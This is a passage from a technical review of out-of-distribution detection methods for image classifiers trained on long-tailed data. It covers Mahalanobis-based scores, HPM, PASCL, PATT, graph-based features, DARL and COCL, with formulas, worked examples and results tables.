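A greater problem for rare classes is that the formula gives the density of the training data, in which trucks are rare, so a typical truck scores as less familiar than a typical airplane. That is right if trucks will be as rare in use as in training. The formulas suggest that including the prior when training the classifier, but leaving it out of the score, would treat the classes equally.

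### Why distances between features fail

Scores based on features can use information that the final layer discards. With ten classes, the logits depend on at most ten directions in feature space. In a network with 512 features, such as ResNet18, at least 502 directions remain in which the features can change without changing any logit. If $W$ is the weight matrix and $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b$$

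so energy and MSP are identical for $h$ and $h+\delta$, however large $\delta$ is. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, measured how much each class varies in these directions and found that the variation is often larger in tail classes than in head classes. An outlier that differs from the training images only in these directions would be invisible to the logits but could still be far away in feature space.

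The Mahalanobis distance often does much worse than energy on long-tailed models. Peng and colleagues trace this to the length of the feature vectors and the covariance estimates.

#### Feature length and class size

Peng and colleagues found that tail-class features were between 1.13 and 1.49 times as long as head-class features in the models they plotted. Suppose a head class and a tail class spread over the same range of angles, but the tail class's features are 1.3 times as long. Their deviations from the class mean are then also 1.3 times as large, and their squared distances, computed with a covariance shared by all classes, are about 1.7 times as large. Ordinary members of the tail class therefore look more like outliers only because their features are longer.

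Other work seems to disagree about which classes have the longer features, but the studies measure different things.

- Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, found longer features for tail classes on training images when they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not find this on test images, and without weight decay there was almost no relation.
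- *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* reports no correlation between class size and the length of the mean feature vector. A mean vector can be short even when the individual features are long, if they point in different directions.
- Li and colleagues start from the view that tail-class features should be made longer, to compensate for short weight vectors. Their training loss does this, and accuracy on CIFAR10-LT rose from 71.1% to 82.5%. This is evidence about what helps classification, and it doesn't establish that tail features are shorter in ordinary networks. The loss also contains a correction for class frequency, and plain logit adjustment reached 80.9% in the same comparison.

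Peng and colleagues do not specify whether they measured training or test images, which matters for a detector. If truck features have a length of 1.3 in training but 1.0 in testing, a new truck whose features point in exactly the same direction as the class mean is still 0.3 away from it. Anyone using a distance score should therefore measure their own model's feature lengths for each class on held-out images.

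Scaling all features to length one removes both problems, but it may also remove useful information. In the GradNorm formula, longer features make an input look more familiar. Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler score that uses only the divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution, without the gradient. Feature length is one of the main things this score leaves out, and its average AUROC on their most imbalanced dataset was 60%, against 71% for GradNorm.

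#### Too few examples for a covariance

A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples has rank at most $n-1$, so the 50 trucks in CIFAR10-LT give an estimated variance of zero in at least 463 of 512 directions. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it is undefined unless a small constant $\lambda$, called a ridge, is added to the variance in every direction. Even a small deviation in a zero-variance direction is then divided by $\lambda$ alone and produces a very large distance.

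Here is a small example with two features. A tail class has two training images, at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Their mean is $(0,0)$, and the estimated variance is 2 in the first direction and 0 in the second. A head class far away has 99 images with a variance of 1 in both directions. Pooling the deviations of both classes from their own means gives variances of about 1.01 and 0.99. With a ridge of 0.01, the squared distances to the tail class are:

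| | Tail class's own covariance | Pooled covariance |
|---|---|---|
| New tail-class image at $(0,1)$ | 100 | 1.0 |
| Outlier at $(3,0)$ | 4.5 | 8.8 |

When the covariance for the tail class is estimated only from its own two training images, a new member is rejected if it differs in a direction along which those images happened not to vary, while an outlier three times as far from the mean is accepted. The head class shows how much images normally vary in that direction, and using this information makes the outlier score as more unusual than the new member.

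Pooling assumes that classes vary in similar ways. Large classes contribute most of the deviations, so a rare class that varies in an unusual way will still get inaccurate distances.

### Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis

Peng and colleagues' Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM) score combines normalised features with a pooled covariance. It requires a frozen network and its $N$ labelled training images, with at least two per class.

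1. Run all training images through the network and record the feature vector $h_i$ of each one.
2. Scale each vector to length one: $z_i = h_i/\lVert h_i\rVert_2$.
3. Compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the scaled vectors in each class.
4. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top+\lambda I$$

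5. For a new input, compute $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert_2$ and take the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\text{HPM}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)$$

The ridge has to suit the scale of the normalised features. A unit-length vector with 512 entries has an average squared entry of about 0.002, so a ridge of 0.01, which was harmless in the example above, would be larger than most of the estimated variances here.

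On CIFAR100-LT, the median effective rank (roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the distance) was 3.3 with separate covariances and 115.5 with HPM.

#### Results on a plain classifier

Peng and colleagues tested HPM on several models, including specially trained ones. The simplest was a classifier trained with cross-entropy and logit adjustment, without auxiliary outliers. The table gives this classifier's AUROC in percent, averaged over the outlier sets.

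| Score | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.32 | 67.96 |
| Energy | 85.06 | 73.44 |
| Mahalanobis, raw features, one covariance per class | 46.49 | 50.40 |
| Mahalanobis, raw features, pooled covariance | 45.39 | 54.81 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features, one covariance per class | 77.65 | 71.95 |
| HPM | 85.67 | 78.35 |

HPM improved on the raw Mahalanobis distance by 39 points on CIFAR10-LT and 28 points on CIFAR100-LT, mostly because the raw distance did so badly. On the same models, it beat the energy score, which takes one line of code and no training images, by 0.6 points on CIFAR10-LT and 4.9 on CIFAR100-LT. Peng and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the 0.6-point gain could easily be noise.

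Normalising the features accounted for most of the improvement. Pooling the covariance made little difference on raw features but added 8 and 6 points on normalised ones. This fits the account above, because a shared covariance makes differences in feature length harmful. The original Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues already shared one covariance among all classes, so the fairer baseline is the row with raw features and a pooled covariance.

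Class frequency may not be the whole explanation. An AUROC below 50% means that outliers usually scored as more familiar than in-distribution images. The tail classes alone can't easily account for that, because an AUROC averaged over all classes would stay well above 50% if the scoring worked properly on the head classes. Peng and colleagues did not run the same comparison on models trained on balanced data, which would show how much of HPM's gain is related to imbalance. They also report AUROC only for all classes together, so it is still unknown whether HPM rejects fewer trucks, even though the argument for HPM is about rare classes.

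The method improved the plain classifier much less on ImageNet-100-LT, a long-tailed set of ImageNet classes, with other ImageNet classes as near outliers. AUROC rose from 52.9% to 63.5%, while specially trained models reached 75% to 88% using the same score. Peng and colleagues give no energy results for this dataset, so it isn't clear whether HPM was the better choice there. The low result suggests that the plain classifier's features did not separate the new classes well enough for any rescaling to help much.

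#### What pooling leaves uncorrected

HPM still estimates each class mean from that class's own images. Suppose the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and the covariance is known exactly. The average squared distance from a new member to a mean estimated from $n$ images is

$$d\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The error in the mean adds 2% to the squared distance with 50 images and 20% with five, the size of the smallest classes in CIFAR100-LT. A 20% increase is large in high dimensions, where squared distances vary little between inputs. With $d=512$, their standard deviation is about 32, and the increase is 102. Real features are not Gaussian and vary mostly in fewer directions, so the effect will be smaller, but it always makes small classes look more like outliers.

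Dividing the distance to each class by $1+1/n_c$ would correct the average under these assumptions. It would not correct for training features lying closer together than the features of new images. This difference is likely to be larger in rare classes, because the network can memorise a few examples. The estimated means of rare classes also depend on which few images the training set contains, which matters when setting a threshold.

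Nearest-neighbour distances can be computed without a covariance, and Sun and colleagues' version already normalises the features. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues included this version in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether HPM would beat it on the same long-tailed models.

### Large pretrained models

All the networks above learned their features from the long-tailed data. A detector can instead start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines an outlier for such a model as an image that belongs to none of the classes the user has named. Most of these detectors use few or no training images of the known classes.

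A brief search found no study that tested outlier detection on large image or image-text models trained or tuned on long-tailed data, so the following points are inferred from the mathematics. The user's class counts can't have influenced the features of a frozen pretrained network, so there is less reason to expect feature length to follow those counts. A class with five images would still have a poorly estimated mean and a sample covariance of rank four at most. Fine-tuning on long-tailed data could let the class counts influence the features. Using class names alone avoids the user's imbalance, but some of the named classes may have been rare in the pretraining data, and the user will seldom know which.

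## Training features that keep rare classes apart from outliers

PASCL, PATT and a graph-based method from 2025 change the network's features instead of the score computed from them. As published, all three need auxiliary outliers. Their evaluations include classification accuracy on tail classes but not false-alarm rates for those classes, so a gain in average AUROC does not show that the detector accepts more images from a rare class such as trucks.

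### PASCL

PASCL stands for Partial and Asymmetric Supervised Contrastive Learning. It adds a contrastive loss to outlier exposure, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes other images away. For one training image $x$, called the anchor, Wang and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_c(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\log\frac{e^{z(x)^\top z(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(x)}e^{z(x)^\top z(a)/\tau}}$$

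Here $z(x)$ is a vector that a small extra network computes from the features. $P(x)$ holds the other images in the batch with the same label as $x$, and $A(x)$ holds every image that the loss compares with $x$, including those in $P(x)$. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1.

The gradient shows what the loss does. If $q_a$ is the share of image $a$ in the sum in the denominator, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial z(x)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_{a\in A(x)} q_a\, z(a) - \frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)} z(p)\Big]$$

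A training step moves the features of $x$ towards those of its own class and away from a weighted average over all the images in the comparison. With $\tau=0.1$, an outlier with a similarity of 0.8 to $x$ has about 400 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.2. Nearly all of the push therefore comes from the outliers with features most similar to those of $x$.

The choice of anchors and comparison images distinguishes PASCL from ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which here treats all outliers as one extra class:

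| Version | Anchors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all images | all images |
| Partial only | tail images and outliers | tail images and outliers |
| Asymmetric only | all in-distribution images | all images |
| PASCL | tail images | tail images and outliers |

Partiality means leaving out the head classes. Wang and colleagues define the tail as the half of the classes with the fewest training images. In CIFAR10-LT, these are dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, which together have 891 of the 12,406 images. A batch of 256 in-distribution images therefore contains about 18 tail images on average. If every in-distribution image were an anchor, about 93% of the terms would concern head classes, which the feature plots show are already separate from outliers.

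Restricting the contrastive loss to the tail classes leaves some imbalance, because dogs supply 43% of the anchors and trucks less than 6%. It also means the contrastive loss never compares a truck with an automobile, which is a head class, so the classification loss alone has to separate those two.

PASCL pushes the features of tail-class images and outliers apart without pulling the outliers' features together. It is asymmetric in that it never uses outliers as anchors. Auxiliary outliers show many different things, so treating them as one class would pull together the features of unrelated images, such as a bus and a beach.

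#### One training batch

Suppose a batch contains two trucks, an airplane and an auxiliary outlier that shows a bus. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

The airplane contributes only to the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$. The bus contributes to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, which pushes its prediction towards equal probabilities. Each truck contributes to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ and is also an anchor that the contrastive loss compares with the other truck and the bus.

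Say the first truck has a similarity of 0.6 to the second truck and 0.7 to the bus. The two exponentials are $e^6\approx 403$ and $e^7\approx 1{,}097$, so the second truck's exponential is 27% of the sum and the contrastive loss is $-\log 0.27\approx 1.3$. The gradient pulls the first truck towards the second and pushes it away from the bus, each with a weight of 0.73. If training raises the similarity between the trucks to 0.8 and lowers the first truck's similarity to the bus to 0.3, the loss falls below 0.01.

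If a batch contains only one truck, $P(x)$ is empty and the formula has no contrastive term with the truck as the anchor, so that term can't push the truck away from the bus either. In random batches of 256 from CIFAR10-LT, a truck is the only one in its batch more than a third of the time. Ordinary supervised contrastive learning avoids this by putting two altered copies of each image into the batch, and PASCL implementations should do the same.

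#### The second stage

Batch normalisation rescales the activations inside a network using their mean and variance. During the first stage of PASCL, those statistics come from a mixture of in-distribution images and outliers. Wang and colleagues argue that the mixture suits detection but not classification, since classification involves only in-distribution images.

They therefore copy the normalisation layers and the final classification layer after the first stage. They freeze everything else and train the copies for three epochs only on in-distribution images, using a logit-adjusted loss. At test time, each image passes through the network twice, once with the original layers to get the detection score and once with the copies to get the class label.

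The copies add less than 0.3 megabytes to a 94-megabyte ResNet50, but the second pass takes extra time. On ImageNet-LT, the second stage, which retrains the normalisation and classification layers together, raised accuracy from 41.3% to 45.5%. Accuracy was 43.4% when only the normalisation layers were retrained, 44.6% when only the classification layer was, and 45.1% when the whole network was.

#### What each component adds

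Wang and colleagues tested the components with images of house numbers (SVHN) as outliers. The table shows means and standard deviations over six runs, in percent. False-alarm rates are for the threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

| Training | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | False alarms, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | False alarms, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.10 ± 1.01 | 16.15 ± 1.52 | 77.61 ± 3.26 | 58.04 ± 4.82 |
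| + ordinary contrastive loss | 95.34 ± 1.58 | 15.12 ± 3.07 | 78.05 ± 2.12 | 59.10 ± 5.03 |
| + partial only | 95.01 ± 1.25 | 15.31 ± 4.35 | 79.46 ± 1.83 | 54.59 ± 3.34 |
| + asymmetric only | 94.91 ± 1.43 | 15.57 ± 1.19 | 79.54 ± 2.38 | 54.27 ± 3.69 |
| + both (PASCL) | 96.63 ± 0.90 | 12.18 ± 3.33 | 80.19 ± 2.19 | 53.45 ± 3.60 |

On CIFAR10-LT, neither component alone improves on the ordinary contrastive loss. Together, they lower the false-alarm rate by 4.0 points compared with outlier exposure, with a rough 95% interval of 0.4 to 7.5 points based on the standard deviations. They also lower it by 2.9 points compared with the ordinary contrastive loss, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

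On CIFAR100-LT, by contrast, each component alone achieves most of the reduction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two should always be used together, but only the CIFAR10-LT results suggest that they depend on each other. House numbers are also a favourable test. They chose this test because PASCL's advantage was relatively large there, which makes the source of that advantage easier to trace.

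A second experiment varied the share of classes treated as the tail and averaged the results over all six outlier sets. On CIFAR10-LT, treating half of the classes as the tail instead of all raised AUROC from 89.7% to 91.1%, but lowered the false-alarm rate only from 33.1% to 32.6%. On CIFAR100-LT, the same change raised AUROC from 73.0% to 73.5% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 67.9% to 66.9%. Treating 40% of the classes as the tail removed most of the gain on CIFAR100-LT, so the setting matters more there than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call the results stable.

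PASCL also beat outlier exposure in two variations of the CIFAR10-LT experiment. It lowered false alarms from 24.7% to 22.8% with an imbalance ratio of 50, and from 33.7% to 33.2% with a larger network, ResNet34.

PASCL's most striking result for tail classes is in classification accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy for the rarer half of the classes rose from 20.9% with outlier exposure to 36.3% with PASCL, while accuracy for the other half rose by only 0.4 points. The copied layers produce these class predictions but play no part in detection. The overall accuracy figures suggest that the second stage accounts for about half of the improvement, so the tail result is weak evidence about detection. The error counts from Liu, Fu and colleagues, described earlier, are more direct evidence and show that PASCL still rejects tail classes disproportionately often.

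### PATT

PASCL can pull the features of a truck image only towards those of the other trucks in its batch. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PATT (Prioritizing Attention to Tail), which replaces those few real examples with an unlimited number of synthetic feature vectors. PATT needs auxiliary outliers both in training and for a correction at test time.

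#### Synthetic features on a sphere

PATT scales features to length one, so that every feature vector is a point on a sphere. It then describes each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a Gaussian on a sphere:

$$p(z\mid y) = Z(\kappa_y)\,e^{\kappa_y\,\mu_y^\top z}$$

The mean direction $\mu_y$ points to the centre of the class, and the concentration $\kappa_y$ determines how tightly the class's features cluster around that direction. At $\kappa_y=0$ they spread evenly over the sphere. $Z$ makes the total probability equal to one. The distribution needs only one direction and one number per class, which are easier to estimate from a rare class's few examples than a full covariance matrix. The training code can update both parameters from batch to batch.

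Drawing enough synthetic features at every training step would be slow, but the average over infinitely many of them has an exact formula. The expected similarity term between a real feature $z_i$ and a synthetic feature $z'$ from class $j$ is

$$M_j(z_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{z_i^\top z'/\tau}\big] = \frac{Z(\kappa_j)}{Z(\tilde\kappa_j)}, \qquad \tilde\kappa_j = \lVert \kappa_j\mu_j + z_i/\tau\rVert$$

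This works because multiplying the density by $e^{z_i^\top z'/\tau}$ gives another function of the same form, with $\kappa_j\mu_j+z_i/\tau$ in place of $\kappa_j\mu_j$. The contrastive loss of He and colleagues can then be rearranged as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}(z_i,y) = -\log\frac{\pi_y\,M_y(z_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,M_j(z_i)}$$

For a tightly concentrated class, $M_j$ depends almost entirely on the similarity to the mean direction. A more spread-out class gives features far from its centre a higher $M_j$ than a tight one does. The class shares $\pi_j$ work as they do in logit adjustment during training. Because trucks have a low share, the network has to make a truck resemble the truck class strongly enough to compensate.

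Synthetic features add limited variety. They form a symmetrical cloud around a direction that the network estimated from 50 trucks. If no training photograph shows a truck from behind, the cloud won't necessarily extend towards the features of that view. A network that has memorised its 50 trucks may also give them nearly identical features, which would make the estimated cloud too narrow.

The full training loss also includes the usual outlier-exposure term and a logit-adjusted classification loss with a temperature, which He and colleagues add to raise the network's confidence on in-distribution images.

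#### The correction at test time

After training, PATT computes one weight for each feature and multiplies every test image's features by these weights. The calculation starts with how much feature $k$ contributes to the logit of class $y$:

$$I_k(x) = h_k(x)\,\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial h_k}$$

With a linear final layer, a feature's contribution to a class is the feature's value times its weight for that class. PATT adds up the contributions over a class-balanced sample of training images and subtracts the contributions over auxiliary outliers, using the predicted class as each outlier's label. It divides every contribution by the share of its class in the training data. It then rescales the results to lie between 0 and 2, so the correction strengthens some features and weakens others.

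In CIFAR10-LT, the division gives a truck's contribution 100 times the weight of an airplane's. An outlier that the network labels as a truck gets the same extra weight with the opposite sign. Features that trucks share with these outliers therefore tend to cancel out, and features found only in trucks become stronger. The final detection score is the energy computed from the corrected features.

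He and colleagues also applied this correction to an ordinary outlier-exposure model for CIFAR100-LT, where it raised AUROC from 72.9% to 74.9%. It could therefore be added to an existing model if the auxiliary outliers are still available. Post-hoc logit adjustment, however, lowered a PATT-trained network's AUROC from 75.5% to 74.0% and its accuracy from 49.6% to 41.2%, as one would expect from correcting for the class shares twice.

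#### Results

He and colleagues use Wang and colleagues' definition of false alarms and take some PASCL figures directly from Wang's paper. The CIFAR results are percentages averaged over six outlier sets.

| Dataset | AUROC, PASCL | AUROC, PATT | False alarms, PASCL | False alarms, PATT | Accuracy, PASCL | Accuracy, PATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 90.99 | 91.62 | 33.36 | 29.89 | 77.08 | 84.77 |
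| CIFAR100-LT | 73.32 | 76.25 | 67.44 | 62.94 | 43.10 | 50.07 |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.00 | 74.13 | 87.53 | 80.57 | 45.49 | 55.14 |

On CIFAR10-LT, PATT's more interesting gains are on two sets of near outliers where PASCL had made almost no difference. PATT reduced false alarms from 57.3% to 51.1% on CIFAR-100 images and from 47.7% to 41.3% on Tiny ImageNet. It did worse than PASCL on textures, with 26.7% false alarms against 23.3%. On CIFAR100-LT, more than half of the average gain in AUROC comes from house numbers.

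The ablation on CIFAR10-LT shows that tail accuracy and detection are only loosely connected. In the first row, an ordinary contrastive loss replaces the one with synthetic features.

| Components | AUROC | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.21 | 58.09 | 78.10 | 63.00 |
| Synthetic features | 74.10 | 49.09 | 79.55 | 66.47 |
| Logit adjustment with temperature | 84.70 | 48.18 | 81.11 | 70.77 |
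| Both | 91.06 | 32.35 | 82.09 | 70.00 |
| Both, with test-time correction | 91.62 | 29.89 | 84.77 | 79.67 |

Adding synthetic features to the adjusted loss cut false alarms by 16 points but slightly lowered tail accuracy. The test-time correction then raised tail accuracy by almost 10 points but cut false alarms by only 2.5. Judging detection of rare inputs by tail accuracy would therefore credit the wrong component. The starting AUROC of 71% is also far below the 90% of plain outlier exposure, so much of the improvement in the table only catches up to that simpler method.

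On ImageNet-LT, He and colleagues report that PATT's accuracy is 34.2% on tail classes, two points below PASCL's, and 69.7% on head classes, 15 points above PASCL's. The split between head and tail may differ for the two methods, since averaging the head and tail figures gives PASCL's overall accuracy exactly but gives 52.0% for PATT instead of the reported 55.1%. Either way, PATT's advantage over PASCL in classification comes from the head classes. He and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates by class, so PATT's effect on the rejection of rare inputs remains unknown.

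### Pretrained features and a graph of images

The two methods above learn their features from the long-tailed training set. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) start with a network trained on a larger dataset, so the initial features don't depend on the long-tailed set having enough images of trucks. They then adjust each image's features using those of similar images.

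#### How it works

1. For the CIFAR experiments, take a ResNet18 pretrained on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. For ImageNet-LT, use a ResNet50 pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.
2. Run additional training epochs on the in-distribution images and auxiliary outliers to update the network's batch-normalisation statistics. Udayangani and colleagues call this step Gaussianization.
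3. Compute the features of all these images and link each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
4. Train a graph convolutional network on the linked images, using the outlier-exposure loss. The detection score is MSP.

The second step is necessary because the normalisation layers still hold means and variances from the pretraining data. When the new images have different statistics, the activations no longer have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Updating the stored values restores both, although this doesn't by itself make the activations Gaussian. The updated values come mostly from head classes and outliers, which supply most of the images.

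Each layer of the graph network mixes an image's features with those of its neighbours. If $H$ holds the features of all images, one to a row, the next layer's features are

$$H' = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H W\big)$$

The matrix $\tilde A$ records which images are linked, including a link from each image to itself. $\tilde D$ holds each image's number of links, and dividing by the square roots of these counts stops images with many links from dominating. $W$ contains the trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Three such layers let information travel across up to three links.

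Suppose each image has a single familiarity score, and a truck photographed from an odd angle scores 0.4. If its four neighbours in the graph are ordinary trucks at 0.8, the plain average of the five scores is 0.72, so the odd truck now looks familiar. If the neighbours were outliers at 0.1, the average would be 0.16 and the detector would be more likely to reject the truck. Because the graph can spread errors as well as correct them, good initial features are essential.

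#### What each step added

The ablation confirms this dependence. Rows without a graph show results for a linear classifier on the network's features. Tail accuracy is measured on the half of the classes with the fewest training images. All figures are in percent.

| Training | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | Tail accuracy, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | Tail accuracy, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure from scratch | 89.77 | 62.80 | 72.91 | 18.04 |
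| From scratch, with graph | 84.25 | 56.62 | 73.93 | 23.82 |
| Pretrained | 91.37 | 59.76 | 72.17 | 25.84 |
| Pretrained, with graph | 96.33 | 83.22 | 81.40 | 39.51 |
| Pretrained, with Gaussianization | 92.59 | 66.28 | 78.01 | 33.38 |
| All three | 97.43 | 88.76 | 85.09 | 51.17 |

The graph raised AUROC by five points on CIFAR10-LT and nine on CIFAR100-LT when used with pretrained features, but lowered it by more than five points on CIFAR10-LT with features learned from scratch. Pretraining alone had little effect on detection. When Udayangani and colleagues added the graph to pretrained features with Gaussianization on CIFAR10-LT, accuracy on rare (tail) classes rose by 22 points, but accuracy on common (head) classes fell from 94.2% to 90.7%.

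A simpler baseline without a graph also did well. Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with auxiliary outliers and used MSP as the score.

| Dataset | AUROC, PASCL | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, graph | Tail accuracy, PASCL | Tail accuracy, fine-tuned | Tail accuracy, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 90.99 | 94.10 | 97.43 | 68.02 | 78.12 | 88.76 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 73.32 | 79.04 | 85.09 | 26.68 | 38.22 | 51.17 |
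| ImageNet-LT | 68.00 | 72.27 | 74.76 | 36.26 | 29.56 | 38.31 |

Fine-tuning alone gives about half of the AUROC gain over PASCL on the CIFAR datasets and nearly two thirds on ImageNet-LT. It is a good first step for anyone with a suitable pretrained network. PASCL trains from scratch, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether its loss would also help a pretrained network.

Udayangani and colleagues also plot errors by class for CIFAR100-LT. The pretrained network alone confused rare classes with outliers much more often than it did common classes. Adding the graph made errors more even across classes. This is the most direct evidence for rare-class detection among the three methods, although it comes from one dataset and a plot without confidence intervals. They define FPR95 the opposite way from Wang and colleagues but reprint Wang and colleagues' results unchanged, so AUROC is the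 safer basis for comparison.

#### The test images help each other

At test time, the method builds a new graph from in-distribution test images and outliers. It doesn't train on test images, but each image's score depends on which others are in the graph. The benchmark helps the method because it contains as many trucks as airplanes, so a truck has plenty of other trucks nearby. It also contains thousands of outliers from the same source, which can help identify one another as outliers.

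A camera that records one truck a week and one outlier a month would not supply groups of either. An isolated truck might link mainly to automobiles or outliers, and a lone outlier might link mainly to familiar images and so look more familiar itself. Linking new images to stored training images could reduce the problem, but then the shortage of training trucks would matter again. A useful test would process images one at a time or in batches with realistic class shares. Udayangani and colleagues do not report such a test in their main experiments.

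Udayangani and colleagues chose the pretrained networks to avoid overlap with the training and test data. But Tiny ImageNet, one of the CIFAR outlier sets, takes its classes from ImageNet, so the ResNet18 was probably trained on labelled examples of many of them. The original DINO models were also trained on ImageNet, including images that ImageNet-LT leaves out to make classes rare. Using pretrained networks is a sensible way to build a detector, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of learning from scarce data.

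### DARL and conflicting gradients

DARL, another 2025 method, addresses conflicts between gradients during training. Two losses conflict when a step that reduces one increases the other. If $g_1$ is the gradient of the loss on rare classes and $g_2$ the gradient of everything else, a small step of size $\eta$ against their sum changes the rare-class loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1^\top g_2\big)$$

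The rare-class loss goes up when $g_1^\top g_2 < -\lVert g_1\rVert^2$, where $g_1$ is the gradient from the rare class and $g_2$ is the gradient from the common classes. If a batch contains only one example of a rare class, such as a truck, $g_1$ is small, and a larger opposing $g_2$ can easily outweigh it.

Peng and colleagues tested DARL, PASCL and PATT on CIFAR10-LT with the same set of detection scores. The table shows versions trained without auxiliary outliers and the plain logit-adjusted classifier from their HPM experiments. The detection columns give AUROC, and all figures are in percent.

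| Training | Energy | MSP | HPM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 85.06 | 81.32 | 85.67 | 84.09 |
| PASCL | 87.08 | 83.53 | 88.89 | 85.78 |
| PATT | 90.17 | 87.47 | 86.78 | 83.01 |
| DARL | 77.20 | 83.78 | 88.72 | 87.71 |

DARL looks like the worst detector with the energy score and nearly the best with HPM. Its features evidently contain information about outliers that barely shows in its logits, so one score isn't enough to judge the training. DARL also has the highest accuracy. Peng and colleagues give no results by class and don't compare DARL with a version that leaves the conflicts unresolved, so these figures can't show whether resolving them helped rare classes.

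PASCL's small advantage over the plain classifier suggests that its changes to training can help even without auxiliary outliers. With auxiliary outliers, PATT's AUROC under the energy score was only 81.8%, eight points lower than without them and ten points below the figure He and colleagues report. The outlier sets may differ, and the common scoring procedure may leave out PATT's test-time correction. Neither difference obviously explains why adding outliers would make detection worse, so PATT's published gains need independent replication.

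The methods differ more clearly in training time. Peng and colleagues report an efficiency score, the logarithm of the best AUROC divided by training time. If the logarithms are base ten, their figures imply that, without auxiliary outliers, DARL took about four times as long to train as the plain classifier, PASCL about five times and PATT about thirteen times.

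## Outlier classes and losses corrected for class frequency

PASCL and PATT keep outlier exposure's uniform target for outliers, while two other strategies replace or adjust it. COCL, EAT and RSCL add one or more classes for outliers, so the network can label a photograph of a beach as an outlier instead of dividing its probability among ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImOOD, Balanced Energy and Open-Sampling change the loss according to how common each class is. These six methods all learn from auxiliary outliers, so their results may depend on how closely those images resemble the test outliers.

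### COCL: one outlier class

COCL (calibrated outlier class learning) is the full method that Miao and colleagues built on their outlier-class model. The classifier has $K$ outputs for the known classes and one more for outliers, and its basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCL}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\big]$$

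with $\lambda = 0.05$. The probability of the extra class, $p_{K+1}(x)$, is the detection score. COCL adds one loss for tail classes, one for head classes, and a correction to the logits at test time.

#### The tail and head losses

COCL trains on batches of 128 in-distribution images. In random batches of that size from CIFAR10-LT, a truck is the only one about 60% of the time, so a contrastive loss like PASCL's would often have no other truck to pull it towards. COCL therefore gives each tail class a prototype, a trainable vector $m_y$ that is available in every batch. For a tail image $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

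$$\mathcal{L}_t(x) = -\log\frac{e^{z(x)^\top m_y/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{z(x)^\top m/\tau}+\sum_{x'\in O} e^{z(x)^\top z(x')/\tau}}$$

Here $z(x)$ is a vector computed from the features, the first sum covers the prototypes of all tail classes, and $O$ is the batch of auxiliary outliers. The loss pulls a truck's vector towards the truck prototype and pushes it away from the other prototypes and the outliers.

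The head loss starts from an auxiliary outlier $x'$ and compares two distances. One is to $x^p$, the outlier in the batch that lies farthest from it, and the other is to $x^n$, a randomly chosen head-class image:

$$\mathcal{L}_h(x') = \max\big(0,\; \lVert z(x')-z(x^p)\rVert^2 - \lVert z(x')-z(x^n)\rVert^2 + 1\big)$$

If the squared distance to the farthest outlier is 1.5 and the squared distance to an airplane is 1.2, the loss is 1.3. It reaches zero only when the airplane's squared distance exceeds the farthest outlier's by at least one. The loss therefore gathers all outliers into one region and keeps head classes outside it. PASCL is designed not to gather outliers this way. The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCL}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_t + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_h$.

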